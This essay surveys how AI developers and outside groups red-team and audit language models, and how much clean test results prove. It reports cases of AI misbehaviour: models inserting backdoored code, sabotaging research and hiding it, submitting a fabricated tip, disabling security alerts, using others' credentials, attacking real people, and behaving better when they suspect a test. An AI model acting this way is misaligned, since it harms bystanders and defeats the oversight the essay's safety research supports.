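OpenAI has included outside experts in its red teaming since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. In 2023 it openly invited applications to its *Red Teaming Network* and chose the members. Ahmad and colleagues described how the company designs a campaign. Internal teams usually set the first priorities, since they know the model best, and choose testers with the relevant expertise. Testing GPT-4 required people who knew the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while testing DALL-E 3 required people who understood misinformation and bias in images. The testers can then broaden or refine the priorities.

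OpenAI decides which version of a model testers get. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but that version behaves differently from the final product. Testing the finished product shows how well the protections work, but by then the public has it too. The company also chooses the interface and writes the instructions, which may be open-ended or specify what to look for. Testers usually record each prompt and answer in a set format, with a category and a rating of the risk. OpenAI checks the findings against its policies, sometimes changes the policies, and turns the useful examples into automatic tests for later models.

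The method has caught real faults. Testers found an unintended behaviour in GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated the user's voice. Others found a way around DALL-E's block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), outsiders also tested the o1 family before its public launch by trying jailbreaks and asking for help with planning real attacks. Still, the company decides which findings count as failures, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that testers and developers may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable.

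A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described three kinds of outside assessment, which the company distinguishes from red teaming. In the first, independent laboratories run their own tests on an early version of a model. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception and offensive hacking, among other risks. Some testers received versions with and without safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

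In the second kind, outsiders check the developer's method instead of repeating its experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that criminals could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so the company showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks. Their advice changed the experiment, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is close to the check on wording that the mildest advocates of outside testing want, although the assessors reviewed the experiment and not the announcement.

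The third kind is expert probing. Biology specialists worked through their own scenarios with a version of the model that answers any request, then rated how much it would help a novice.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rule removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. Under the contract extracts it released, anything a tester creates or discovers with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. METR and Apollo Research have published reports under this system. But when another assessor publishes no report, readers cannot tell whether that assessor found nothing, chose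 not to write or failed to get approval.

Government testers may get more access. Anthropic gave the American and British institutes prototypes of its safeguards before launch, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic concluded that this access helped the institutes find more sophisticated weaknesses. No company could offer an unprotected model to the public, which is the strongest practical argument for selecting testers.

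### Attacking one's own alignment methods

Selected testers can also examine alignment claims, which a jailbreaking contest mostly does not test. The UK's AISI has tried this on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described simulations in which the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had chances to sabotage the development of future systems.

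Anthropic has given some of its own staff a similar job. In 2024 the researcher Evan Hubinger started its Alignment Stress-Testing team, initially with two colleagues. The team's mandate is to attack the company's alignment methods and evaluations and to show, if true, that they will not work. It assesses whether the routine safety tests, which it does not run itself, and the promises based on them would be good enough to deal with a dangerous model.

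*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) explained that by October that year the team had a formal role in Anthropic's decisions. Whenever the company writes a report on a model's dangerous abilities or the safeguards against them, the team looks for flaws in it before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy decide what to do. Hubinger called this a "second line of defense".

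The team also builds misaligned models on purpose, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In its best-known project, "Sleeper Agents", researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code under particular circumstances, then found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such models are useful for checking a safety argument because the researchers know what is wrong with them. If the company's tests pass a model that its own staff deliberately made misaligned, the tests are not good enough.

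Outsiders who can only chat with a model cannot do this kind of work. But the team's members report to the people whose work they criticise, and outsiders see only what the company lets the team publish. Anthropic partly remedied this in the sabotage report, for which Hubinger and a colleague wrote the internal review and METR wrote the external one.

### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment and safety tests on each other's publicly available models through their developer APIs. Each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other. They published their findings on the same day in August.

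*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. An automated agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, generally without being told which model had taken part.

The testers found no model egregiously misaligned. Their summary judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as Claude, but their detailed findings placed o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse when the standing instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on subjects such as planning terrorist attacks, often in response to a simple request. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with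 sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model at first questioned a user's apparent delusions and then came to agree with them.

In the other half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, though the test was harder for OpenAI's own models because it was built from attacks that had worked on them. Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. After reading many of the answers, however, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap on one benchmark to the automatic grader, which had marked careful partial answers as failures. On tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

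Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had designed its test setup for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out the tests that depended on that reasoning.

A competitor is a promising tester because it has the skill and no wish to flatter, but the joint exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI produced few surprises. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. That may mean OpenAI's internal tests were working, or that researchers at both companies had similar ideas about where to look. The exercise also came too late to affect any claim made at launch, and OpenAI had replaced its models with GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint projects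 to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought it would be more practical for developers to publish their test materials for others to use.

### "Security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection to all these arrangements. The team at Carnegie Mellon University studied six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what anyone should disclose. Crowds with limited time tended to pursue whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder risks might go untested. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. The organisers published specific examples of the harm they had found in only three of the six cases.

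Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might red-team effectively in private. They objected to companies and regulators treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk, which they said verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. This criticism is awkward for defenders of selected testing, who ask the public to trust work it mostly cannot see.

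Ahmad and colleagues cited the paper when they wrote that red teaming is no panacea, and thanked Feffer for comments on their draft. Feffer and colleagues had also drawn up a list of questions that any exercise should answer. Measured against some of them, later practice looks like this:

| Question | Anthropic's safeguards report, 2025 | OpenAI's external testing, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did people test? | Mostly earlier filters; the release version had automated tests and some red teaming | Depends on the campaign; can include versions without safeguards |
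| What threat did they have in mind? | Published in summary, with details kept internal | OpenAI sets first priorities, which testers can widen |
| What counted as a success? | In the public trial, answers to all eight questions | No general pass mark |
| What did it cost? | Attackers' hours and bounty payments published | Pays assessors, but gives no amounts |
| Who can read the findings? | The public gets a redacted version | Summaries in system cards; testers' own reports after approval |

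The objection about scope is now somewhat weaker. Anthropic named a threat, described the attackers' effort and disclosed that the main trials used a different system, which is far more than developers disclosed in most of the 2024 cases. OpenAI disclosed its contract terms, which helps readers judge the testers' independence. But disclosure is still voluntary, the two companies report different things, and a less careful developer could say "external red team" and disclose almost nothing.

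Who decides whether a result is good enough remains largely unsettled. Ahmad and colleagues themselves wrote that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it finds. Both companies still set their own thresholds. An outsider could set the threshold before testing begins without seeing any dangerous answers, so the reasons for keeping the trial closed don't justify leaving that decision to the developer.

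## The case that jailbreaks are the wrong test of alignment

Some researchers think jailbreaks are the wrong thing for a red-teaming exercise to measure when the claim being tested is about alignment, because alignment concerns what a model does of its own accord.

Jailbreaks test whether a user can trick a model into misbehaving, not whether the model would misbehave on its own. Similarly, an inspector who hands a pharmacist a hundred forged prescriptions will learn a lot about how easily the pharmacist is fooled, but nothing about whether the pharmacist steals pills from the stockroom.

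Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, describes a failure by Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and carry out examples of using web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip through its form. The instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. Nobody had tricked the model or wanted a false tip, so a jailbreak contest would not have revealed this behaviour.

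The same article reports that, in their 2026 simulations, Lynch and colleagues distinguished between helping a user do harm and acting against the user's instructions, because the two problems need different remedies. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11.

Jailbreak resistance can also change while alignment scores stay about the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for those two models. OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it had to adjust what they refuse. But they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

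### Brittle alignment

The opposing view is that this division is too simple. If anyone determined enough can talk a model into doing harm, then it behaves well only in the situations its developer trained it on, and its alignment is brittle.

Older research used the word "alignment" in a way that favours this view. By 2023, however, companies were tuning chatbots to be "helpful and harmless", and researchers called the result alignment, including the refusals. That year Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* whether this alignment would hold against a user who searches for the worst possible input. The automated text attacks then available mostly failed, but the researchers found by brute force that harmful inputs existed. They concluded that the failure of known attacks did not show the models to be robust. Attacks on models that accepted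 images as well as text succeeded easily. The researchers predicted that better text attacks would follow, and Zou, Wang and colleagues published one about a month later.

Under this definition of alignment, which is still reflected in the name "deliberative alignment", a jailbreak shows that a model is not aligned. Developers now often use the word only for how a model behaves without an attacker, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

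Developers use test results to steer training, which may make a model behave well in general or only in the tested situations. A jailbreak is evidence that training fixed only the tested situations, since a few sentences can be enough to get forbidden behaviour from a model that would otherwise refuse. A developer can reduce the problem by searching for new failures instead of rerunning a fixed list of tests, but it then selects for models that withstand its own testers.

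Language models also have no single fixed character. A model that has read enough about treacherous AIs can predict what one would do, and can therefore act like one when prompted. If the model also controls an email account or a company's code, it can do the same harm whether the bad goal came from training or from a prompt. The person who wrote the prompt may also mean no harm. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic advised customers to be careful with instructions such as "take initiative", which could lead the model to act drastically when it thought users were doing something seriously wrong.

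The origin of a goal matters a great deal to whoever has to contain it. When a user talks a model into harm, the developer can trace the account and block the method, and the model goes on behaving normally for everyone else. A goal that came from training would be present in every copy, including the ones the developer uses to write its own code. A model that held firmly to a bad goal would also resist jailbreaks very well, which seems a decisive reason not to use jailbreak resistance as a measure of alignment. Whether a successful jailbreak counts against an alignment claim still depends on the claim.

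### What a jailbreak implies for three claims

| Claim | If a jailbreak works | If every jailbreak fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses requests for help with weapons | The claim is false for that method and that request | Some support, depending on the attackers' skill and effort |
| The model does not deceive its operator | Little, if the attacker asked for the deception; more, if an ordinary instruction would bring it on | Hardly any support, since few attackers look for this |
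| The model has no hidden goal | Nothing directly, though the model may reveal something useful to an auditor | No support, since a model hiding a goal would also refuse |

Jailbreaks are a suitable test of the claim about weapons because it is a claim about safeguards. One successful jailbreak disproves "always refuses" if the answer really would help with a weapon, but it does not disprove a rate, such as OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

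Suppose an airline uses an AI agent, built on another company's model, to handle refunds, and a customer persuades it to record a manager's approval that never happened. The agent has deceived the airline, but the customer planned it, and the airline has the same remedy as for any other fraud. It is more worrying if the agent invents the approval because someone told it to clear the queue by five o'clock. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a real case with no attacker. A user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the office chat service, and the agent took this to include the security system's notifications and switched off the alerts.

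Hidden goals are the hardest case for jailbreak tests, because a model with a secret aim has good reason to refuse questions about weapons, as its developer wants, while people are watching. Jailbreaks can still help auditors. A model that has dropped its usual manner may produce text that reveals how it was trained, and auditors have used such methods alongside others to uncover a goal deliberately planted in a model.

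### The audit gap

Governments have begun to write rules that assume the harder questions can be answered. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists three properties that the rules increasingly call on developers to show: a model has no hidden objectives, it shows no early signs of escaping human control, and any ability it has to cause a catastrophe stays within known bounds.

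They call the resulting problem the audit gap. They examined 21 laws and frameworks, including 17 adopted since 2019 in 13 jurisdictions. For each, they estimated the level of access that its evidence assumes and compared it with the access that independent testers routinely get. The testers lacked the access to check at least one kind of claim in every case.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such a report is of little use unless the developer can tell whether its model might slip out of control. Yet the state accepts the developer's own account. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have brought in third parties to assess safety. The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. It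 requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but doesn't say how anyone would check that they can.

Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, comes out best because it mostly concerns things a tester can measure from the outside, such as bias against a group of people or robustness to a specified set of altered inputs. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what a model does, as sufficient for claims like these. They also accept it as proof that a model *has* some ability, because a model that performs a task has shown that it can.

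Adversarial testing fails when a developer has to show that something is absent and the model might be concealing it. Two models could produce identical transcripts in a thousand tests even though one wants what its developer wants and the other is waiting for the tests to end. Both were nearly certain to pass, so passing barely changes the odds that a model is one or the other. More tests of the same kind won't separate them, although a test that catches the second model off guard would. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when no independent party can reproduce the check, or when the evidence is of the wrong kind. A fragile claim can still be true, and the safety claim based on Anthropic's perfect blackmail scores may be an example.

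Seth and Sankarapu's reading of the rules is open to question. No clause in SB 53 requires a developer to prove that its model has no hidden goal; they inferred the requirement from what a meaningful risk report would have to contain. If a state wanted only an honest description of a company's checks, the gap would be smaller or absent. They also compared only four of the 21 instruments with the legal text and relied on summaries for the others, and they concede that their ratings of tester access mix description with judgement. These points don't show that behavioural testing can rule out concealment, but they weaken the charge that lawmakers have already demanded the impossible.

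Two objections to their argument go further. The first is that regulators already accept behavioural tests for aircraft and medical devices, together with a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, and that physics limits the rest. The second objection is that a developer can restrict what a model is able to do, whatever its goals, so that even a treacherous model would cause little damage. They see this approach, known as AI control, as a complement to their own, because it limits risk only as long as the restrictions hold. It has the practical advantage that outsiders can test the restrictions by attacking them.

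### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that testers also collect evidence from the model's internals. Testers could train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to detect something such as deception from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. With *activation patching*, they would replace some of those numbers with ones from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes, which indicates which parts of the model produce it. They would also compare the model before and after safety training, to check that the training created whatever the other two methods found.

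Under the proposed pilot, the developer makes a specific claim and supplies all three kinds of evidence. An outside verifier repeats the work inside a sealed computing environment so that nobody can copy the weights. An independent body sets the minimum scores beforehand, which would answer the complaint that developers choose their own thresholds. The developer and verifier agree on a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the evidence does not hold up.

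A probe must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the probe always rates a deceptive answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Seth and Sankarapu took this minimum from 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of non-deceptive answers, the best of these probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

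Those are impressive numbers, but the probe was trained on labelled examples of deception, which the researchers had because they set up the deception themselves. Nobody has labelled examples of a model hiding a goal that arose by accident, and such a goal might look quite different inside the network.

The pilot is also limited to claims that a verifier can decide using a fresh set of examples. Its sample claim, that a model refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, is a safeguard claim, which red teams can already test from the outside. Internal evidence might explain why the model refuses, and so how likely it is to keep refusing. But in its present form the pilot would not accept the claim that a model has no hidden goal, which is the kind of claim that prompted the proposal.

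Seth and Sankarapu admit other difficulties. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to unrelated things, and a probe can give reproducible results while tracking the wrong concept. A developer could also train a model to score well on the probe. They hope three methods will be harder to fool than one. Probes and small patching experiments can run in sealed environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet in full on models above about 400 billion. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should ask developers for more modest claims instead of accepting weak proof of ambitious ones.

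### A search for a planted objective

The best way to test whether auditors can find a hidden goal is to train a model to have one, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that the graders favor recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and left the rest out of this training. It exploited those too, which suggested that it had learned to seek high scores from the graders in general. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

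Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. Their methods included breaking activations down into interpretable features, searching the training data, and attacking the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, failed. In a follow-up, people who already knew the objective compared eight auditing techniques.

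Seth and Sankarapu fairly cite the game as a success for methods that look inside a model, but the winning teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. We can't tell from the game how well they would have done with the weights alone, and the training data might not contain such direct evidence of an objective that arose by accident. One losing team is also a small sample. And since every team investigated a model that had a hidden objective, we can't tell how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that didn't.

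Even so, the result bears unusually directly on the dispute about outside testing. It favours giving a few testers deep access over giving many people access only through the chat window, at least when the question is what goals a model has. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Pre-Deployment Auditing Can Catch an Overt Saboteur*, whose title limits the claim to overt saboteurs.

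### Training against covert actions

An outside organisation can also test whether a fix for bad behaviour works. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. Nobody could measure scheming directly, so the researchers counted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

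"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" applies OpenAI's method of training a model to recall written rules and reason from them, with rules against covert action and deception. It tests the trained models on 26 evaluations, comprising more than 180 simulated situations, that differ greatly from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its smaller o4-mini.

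In a harder test, the researchers applied the new training to models they had previously trained to pursue a hidden goal. The new training largely removed the habit, though more red teaming still found misbehaviour. A developer that reported only the drop from 13% to 0.4% would have left out this test, the most informative part of the study.

Test awareness complicates the result, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be evaluating their alignment. When the researchers altered how aware the models were, covert actions became more common as awareness fell. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. The rate in ordinary use might therefore be well above 0.4%, and the study gives no way to estimate by how much. They could detect the models' awareness only by reading their reasoning, and they warned that this would become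 harder as models stop reasoning in plain English.

People who distrust jailbreaks want more adversarial testing of this kind. Without trying to talk o3 into anything, the testers built situations in which cheating would be advantageous, then checked whether the model still behaved well when it did not suspect a test.

### Models that recognise the test

The problem has grown since then. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI said in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz pointed out that the earlier model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing it down, and concluded that future versions will probably always suspect a test unless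 OpenAI changes course.

Test awareness seems to have made models look better in the anti-scheming study, but a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published for OpenAI in November 2026 found the reverse. According to Infobae, they tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from real, anonymised use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse on the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Across the six, models mentioned an evaluation in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

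The models' success depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts, and in 61.3% of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of the attempts where they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Presumably they took the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that they had matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

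OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. Fixed tests may therefore still support a claim that a new model is better than the old one, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will misbehave. OpenAI now also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user.

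An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 is a reason to take a model's misbehaviour seriously even when its reasoning shows that it thought it was in a simulation. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

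Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that finds bad reasons to believe nothing is real is dangerous in the real world. When a model suspects it is being tested, misbehaviour still counts against it, but good behaviour counts for much less than it appears to.

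Testers have relied on models' written reasoning to spot all this, and that reasoning is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the institute's December report, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

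### METR's review of a "low" risk

All of these difficulties bear on Anthropic's most ambitious alignment claim of 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document.

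Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act undetected, that expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low, and that undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For this it cited experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It then argued that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of the remaining harm, though it called this only "somewhat likely" for undetected, pervasive misalignment. It also included Claude's review of the assessment.

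The case is stronger than a perfect score on a blackmail test because it does not depend on the alignment tests alone. But Anthropic acknowledged that test awareness might be more common, and the models' covert abilities stronger, than it believed, and that both abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Each of these would weaken several parts of the case at once.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected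 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR agreed with the rating but not with the alignment argument for it. The difference matters when a more capable model arrives. If a company's earlier models were safe mostly because they could not cause a catastrophe, its safety claim no longer holds, and better behaviour on tests that the new model can recognise is not enough to re-establish it.

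For their review, which they described as relatively lightweight, Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could not rerun the tests or inspect the models, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, and did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

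In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same document, on the danger of AI speeding up its own development. This time Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The October reviewers could not have reached such a specific disagreement about misalignment from the report alone.

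## How much a test without failures proves

METR's reviewers weighed Anthropic's evidence by judgement. A clean result, meaning a test in which nobody found a failure, is a simple kind of evidence, and a tester can use a formula to calculate how much it proves.

Suppose a chatbot receives 300 forbidden requests and refuses all of them. If it complied with 1% of such requests, the chance of it refusing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that complied more often would be even less likely to refuse them all. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true compliance rate is below about 1%. In general, if n independent trials produce no failures, the tester can say with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

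Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it when a journal reports a complication rate of zero, or when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. Drug companies use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not occur in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. The review warns that this can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower.

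The limit matters because even rare failures add up over many requests. If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 requests, a company that handles 10 million should expect about 100 failures. A test of 300 requests would find no failures 99.7% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 trials without a failure.

Many alignment tests are much smaller than 300 trials. Lynch and colleagues saw no Claude model secretly sabotage the simulated research, but they ran each model only 20 times. The rule of three is rough for so few runs, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 14% on the sabotage rate.

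### From a clean result to a change of belief

A 95% limit does not give the probability that a model is safe, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test without failures should change that belief.

Suppose a model is either unsafe, giving a harmful answer to a fraction pᵤ of the test prompts, or acceptable, doing so for a smaller fraction pₛ. The unsafe model gets through one prompt without harm with probability 1 − pᵤ, and the acceptable one with probability 1 − pₛ. If the prompts are independent, the chances of getting through all n of them are (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ and (1 − pₛ)ⁿ. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for a clean result:

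((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ

The tester multiplies the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes it very unlikely that the model is unsafe.

Kaur usually sets the acceptable model's harm rate at half the unsafe model's, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.001 and the acceptable model's is 0.0005, the unsafe model has a 59% chance of completing all 520 prompts without a failure, and the acceptable model has a 77% chance. The ratio of these two chances is 0.77, so a tester who thought the two models equally likely should lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

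The same 520 prompts without a failure are much stronger evidence about a more common harm. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

A tester can also ask how often an unsafe model would pass, which Kaur calls false certification. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep it just under 5%, almost the same calculation as the rule of three. At 0.1%, even 520 prompts would pass the unsafe model 59% of the time. These are the numbers of clean prompts that different aims require:

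| Aim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every aim if the failure rate is 1 in 100, but if the rate is 1 in 1,000, it is enough only to halve the odds.

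### Where larger benchmarks stop helping

Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change belief on a fixed testing budget. The ceiling for a result with no failures is lower when the harm is rarer.

Suppose a tester can run 100,000 prompts and wants a test without failures to at least halve the odds that a model is unsafe, where a safe model would be half as harmful as an unsafe one. This is possible only if the unsafe model's harm rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, the unsafe model would fail about 1.4 times on average, and would pass without a failure 25% of the time. The safe model would pass 50% of the time, so a test without failures would just halve the odds. If the harm is rarer, 100,000 independent prompts are not enough, however varied they are.

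The figure depends on Kaur's assumptions, especially the prompt budget. Ten times as many prompts lower the boundary tenfold, and automated testing is making prompts cheaper. Comparing the unsafe model with a perfect one, instead of one that is half as harmful, lowers the boundary only to about 0.7 in 100,000. A tester can also count near misses as failures, which raises the measured rate and may lift it above the boundary.

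Nobody has good measurements of how often models help with biological or chemical weapons, so Kaur does not claim that these rates fall below the boundary. If they do, a developer that reports no harmful answers on a larger benchmark adds hardly anything to its case and needs another kind of evidence.

### "Nobody broke it" and "someone broke it"

Passing a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence about rare harms because even an unsafe model passes almost every item. A skilled attacker's failure can be much stronger evidence. Kaur considers an attacker whose campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds, so the failure provides 3.17 bits. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence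 that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

The 90% and 10% are illustrative figures for whole campaigns. An expert who tries a hundred approaches, adjusting each after seeing the last, has run one trial. A second trial needs another attacker to start afresh. So the roughly 100,000 attempts in the Fable 5 bounty are not equivalent to a benchmark of 100,000 prompts. How much the bounty proves depends on how many hunters worked separately and how often they would have broken a worse model.

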